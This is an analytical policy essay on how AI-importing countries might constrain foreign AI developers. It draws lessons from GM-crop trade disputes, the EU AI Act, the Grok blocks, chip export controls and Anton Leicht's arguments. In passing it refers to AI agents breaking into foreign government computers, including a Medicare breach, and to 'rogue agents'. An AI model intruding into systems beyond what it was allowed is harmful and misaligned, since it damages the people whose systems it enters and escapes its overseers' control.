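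Outsiders can also challenge an importer's rules under other treaties. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the European Community had stopped approving genetically modified crops. The Community cited the Cartagena Protocol in its defence. In 2006 a WTO panel held that it did not have to take the protocol into account, because the complainants were not parties to it. More broadly, it held that a panel must consider another treaty in interpreting WTO agreements only if that treaty applies between all WTO members. On that view, a single member that stays out of an importers' treaty can deprive the others of this defence, even in disputes among themselves. The panel left open what it would do if both sides in a dispute had joined the treaty and agreed that it was relevant.

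The Community lost on narrow grounds. ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* explains that the panel found "undue delay" in approvals and ruled against several national bans because the governments had not assessed the risks. The panel did not rule on whether modified crops were safe or whether the approval law itself was legal. The Community had resumed approvals in 2004 and said the ruling would have no practical impact. According to the WTO (2010), it had authorized 34 modified organisms between the start of the case and December 2010, though the United States was still complaining about delays. The Community therefore kept its approval system but could not use it to postpone decisions indefinitely.

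Mexico, which belongs to the protocol, prepared less and did worse. In February 2023 it banned genetically modified corn in tortillas and dough and planned to phase it out of other food and animal feed. The United States challenged the decree under their trade agreement with Canada and won on all seven claims, according to a statement by the American trade representative (USTR), *United States Prevails in USMCA Dispute on Biotech Corn* (2024). The arbitrators found that Mexico had compiled a database of studies but had not carried out a proper risk assessment. The ban had hardly hurt trade. Mexico was the largest foreign customer for American corn and bought $5.6 billion of it in 2024, according to USTR's *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute*.

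A government that wants to restrict a foreign AI model would therefore do well to test it first, publish its reasons and keep to a deadline. Many importing countries lack the staff and the access to the model that this requires. The North American agreement also stops Canada and Mexico from demanding a company's source code as a general condition of sale, though their regulators may ask for it in a specific investigation.

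### Seeds, agents and downloads

Importers of modified crops were in a stronger bargaining position than most victims of pollution when they obtained rules, because an importer can refuse seed and the exporter then loses a sale. Norway could not stop sulphur at its border, and Egypt cannot replace the Nile with another river.

A chatbot sold by subscription is fairly like seed, since the company needs customers, a way to collect payment and usually permission to operate. But an agent that breaks into a foreign computer needs none of these. A government can't refuse entry to an agent that gets in through a flaw in a government website, and it has no sale to cancel afterwards unless the same company sells it other services.

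Downloaded models are even harder to control. Seeds are a partial precedent because they can also be copied. In the late 1990s, Brazilian farmers planted genetically modified soybeans smuggled from Argentina while the crop was still illegal in Brazil, and it spread so widely that the government eventually legalized it. Anyone with enough storage can copy a model in hours, without moving sacks across a border or waiting for a harvest.

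The Cartagena Protocol has a rule for accidents, which is closer to the problem of rogue agents than its consent procedure is. If a member learns of a release that may cross a border and is likely to do significant harm, it must immediately notify and consult the states that may be affected. It must tell them what escaped, when, and what they could do about it.

This rule would have had three weaknesses in the Medicare breach. The duty falls on the government, so American officials would have had to know what OpenAI knew, which requires a domestic law that makes companies report. The rule covers only harm likely to be significant, and the breach did little direct damage. It also would not bind the United States unless the United States joined. The rule would be most useful if a host had already accepted it, but importers cannot make a host accept it by refusing a product.

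### Conditions on sale

Any country can set conditions for companies that sell AI to its residents, but only a large market is likely to change how a company builds its models. Europe has the best chance. If a separate European version is too expensive to develop, a company may apply European rules everywhere. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect. The usual example is the EU's data protection law, which many companies also followed outside Europe.

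The EU's AI Act tests whether this works for AI. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply, and by August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed it, while Meta had refused.

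The EU has since amended the law to delay its duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). Those duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit decisions. The delay is a sign of weakening political support, but it did not remove the separate duties on developers of frontier models. The same amendment also banned, from December 2026, apps that make fake nude images of people, so the EU was evidently still willing to act quickly against a harm that almost nobody defends.

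EU rules also burden European users. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU, citing the unpredictability of European regulators. European companies may also lose business to competitors elsewhere if they have to wait for better systems. These harms limit how far the EU can go, because fines do not deter a developer that is prepared to leave the EU market.

Conditions on sale can cover some harms that do not involve a sale, as Australia's planned rules for frontier companies would. Their effect depends on whether the company has something to lose in the country that sets them, as with Singapore's haze law.

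### Switching a service off

Governments can also order internet providers to block a service. Indonesia and Malaysia did this to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, on 10 and 11 January 2026. Users had been asking Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent. Within days the company said it would stop Grok from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothes. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after the company promised further safeguards.

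Blocking Grok caused little disruption in either country, because residents had other chatbots and many could get around the block with software that disguises their location. British and Californian authorities opened investigations in the same week, and campaigners had been demanding changes since the start of the month, so the blocks may not explain the apparent success on their own. The company also applied some of its restrictions only in countries where such images were illegal, so countries with a clear law were better protected than those without one.

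Blocking a service works best when people can do without it, and would be much harder once hospitals, banks and ministries depended on it. It hardly helps against agents operated from abroad, because they do not have to come through a company's public website and may still reach the country after the state blocks that site.

### Machines that make chips

A few importing countries control supplies that AI developers cannot easily replace. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Germany supplies the mirrors for these machines, and Japan makes other essential chipmaking equipment and materials. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea produce most of the world's advanced processors and memory.

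Governments have used this control, but on behalf of one host against the other. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, and it later restricted some older ones. The restrictions made it harder for Chinese companies to obtain computing power, but they still produced the best models that anyone can download. A similar restriction on the United States would probably also take years to have much effect, because factories would keep using the machines they already had.

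Withholding chipmaking equipment would be far more damaging to the countries that did it. ASML's machines contain American components, so the United States could stop production in return. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also depend on the United States for much of their defence. Threatening to withhold equipment to get incident reports would be grossly disproportionate. The threat might be believable if a government thought frontier AI endangered its survival, but withholding equipment works slowly and could be useless by then.

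### Buying or building together

Smaller importers could have more influence if they negotiated as a group. Suppose the source's companies bear the whole 16 million loss from accepting the best joint level of abatement in the first pollution example, and six importing countries each bring them 3 million in profit. No country can change the companies' behaviour alone. If all six make the same demand, the companies would lose 18 million by refusing, so they should accept. But if one country takes a separate deal, they would lose only 15 million by refusing, which is less than they would lose by accepting.

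In *Import Imperatives*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht proposes joint negotiations over supply. He worries that exporters might raise prices, divert scarce computing power to other uses, or cut off access. Importers cannot stockpile AI services as they can oil, so he recommends government-backed contracts with several developers, software that lets users switch between models, and secure domestic data centres for the most sensitive work.

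These contracts would mainly secure access, but a group of buyers could add safety terms. For example, it could require a developer to give warning within 72 hours of discovering that one of its agents has entered a member's computers. A developer might agree to that far more readily than to a delay in releasing models. But most deals so far have involved only one country, dealing with either one developer or the United States, and Leicht describes them as limited in scope. One that he admired, a technology agreement between Britain and the United States, has stalled.

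Importers could also build their own frontier models to avoid depending on the hosts. Leicht thinks this is hopeless. Developers need enormous amounts of capital, energy and chips, and he expects the most ambitious projects elsewhere to reach the computing capacity the United States had a year earlier. A government that has spent several hundred million on a national champion may also find it embarrassing to stop, and may make its officials use an inferior product to keep the company alive.

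He does see some value in a cheaper developer that stays a little behind the frontier, such as France's Mistral, because its customers would have a fallback. Importers might also benefit from having a capable joint laboratory. The planned channel between the United States and China depends on each host having incidents to warn the other about, and importers with such a laboratory could exchange similar warnings with the hosts. But the importers would then also be a source of risk and have something to lose from strict rules, so they might be less eager to demand them.

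### What hosts can do in return

The United States has repeatedly retaliated, or threatened to retaliate, against foreign digital rules. In February 2025 President Trump told officials to consider tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations burdened American companies. That June he broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on large technology companies. Canada abandoned the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. In August he threatened countries that kept such taxes or rules with tariffs and with restrictions on exports of American chips.

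The administration has also punished individuals. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had helped create the EU's law on online platforms. The EU protested and kept the law. The visa bans harmed the EU much less than a tariff would have, so they were unlikely to force a repeal.

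These cases concerned taxes and online speech, not AI safety, and the administration might care less about a rule requiring prompt warning of a break-in. Still, Canada, which sends most of its exports to the United States, gave way faster than the much larger EU. Retaliation is also easier against one importer at a time. In the example with six countries, the joint gain from abatement is 32 million, or about 5.3 million each if they share it equally. A tariff that cost any one of them 6 million would give it a reason to drop out, and the group would break up without it.

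The United States can also stop the supply of AI itself. In June 2026 it applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, and the company withdrew both models from all users, including Americans. The government was not retaliating against anyone's digital rules, but foreign hospitals and companies that relied on the models still lost them, and their governments had no say in when access would return.

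Leicht had described a cut-off as the "nuclear option", because it would destroy an exporter's credibility and ruin its companies for a long time. The June order suggests that a short interruption is much more likely. It lasted 19 days, applied to a few products, and had a security rationale that foreign governments could hardly dismiss. A host could impose another without admitting that it wanted to pressure anyone.

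The interruption also hurt the United States, because American users lost the models and Anthropic earned nothing by withdrawing them. Each such episode also gives importers a reason to adopt Chinese models that they can download and keep. American officials want their allies to buy American AI, and frequent cut-offs would defeat that aim. Importers therefore have some protection against cut-offs, provided the alternatives are good enough.

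China can retaliate as well, though importers have given it less reason to do so over AI. Chinese developers can respond to strict conditions of sale by publishing a model's weights for users to download. The importing state could then fine a local company for using the model, but it would have lost its influence over the developer.

### Are importers wasting their effort?

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that most attempts to regulate frontier developers from outside are a mistake.

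He argues that such rules work best when few politicians notice them. Officials could once write a technical law, wait for companies to build compliance departments, and rely on habit to keep it in place. AI is now too prominent for that. If a European rule became burdensome, the developers would ask the American government for help, and the EU would probably not enforce it.

Leicht is equally doubtful about international appeals, because the UN has no authority over a subject if a major power refuses to cooperate on it. He credits two campaigning organizations, Conjecture and ControlAI, with facing the problem honestly. They proposed that middle powers (influential countries other than the United States and China) join forces and threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. Leicht replies that such a coalition would never hold together, because any member could gain a great deal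 by deserting it.

He also thinks these efforts do harm, because Americans come to associate AI safety with foreign control, and governments elsewhere stop listening to advocates who ask them to use their limited influence on a global cause. He would prefer that the advocates help middle powers defend themselves against misuse, protect their economies and secure reliable access to AI.

Much of this fits the record. Canada gave up its tax within days, the EU postponed part of its law, and the United States has rejected outside control of AI in almost every forum. But Leicht mainly asks whether importers can change how American companies develop their models, and importers also want things that would be much easier for those companies to provide. The clearest example is prompt warning of a break-in. A developer could send the warning by email, so it would gain little by asking Washington to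 start a trade dispute over the requirement.

Leicht concedes that the EU's code of practice is an effective way to implement the Act's safety rules, but doubts that it adds much to SB 53, a Californian law that requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. He may be right for Americans. But the reports under SB 53 go to Californian officials, who have no duty to pass them to the Australian government. An importing state that wants to be told about incidents that affect it needs its own rule or contract.

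The Cartagena Protocol also counts against the strongest version of his claim. American officials thought the negotiations unnecessary and helped stop them in 1999, and the United States never joined the protocol. But American companies still have to satisfy the import laws of the countries that did. Those countries could refuse American crops more easily than a country today could refuse the best American AI models, because they could buy ordinary maize or soybeans from someone else. A country that refuses the models may have to accept noticeably worse ones.

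His point about scarce resources is persuasive for a small organization that has to choose its projects, but it applies less to governments. Norway and Finland can call for control of frontier models and still pay for better cyber defences, and neither has to withdraw its signature to negotiate a supply contract. It is harder to say whether foreign campaigns make Americans more hostile to safety rules, since the administration objects to international regulation on many subjects besides AI.

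Leicht leaves open the possibility that middle powers could influence development later, if they first became stronger. Some of the measures he recommends would strengthen them. If a country's hospitals can switch between suppliers within a week, they are less vulnerable to a cut-off, and the government can refuse an unsafe model with much less disruption.
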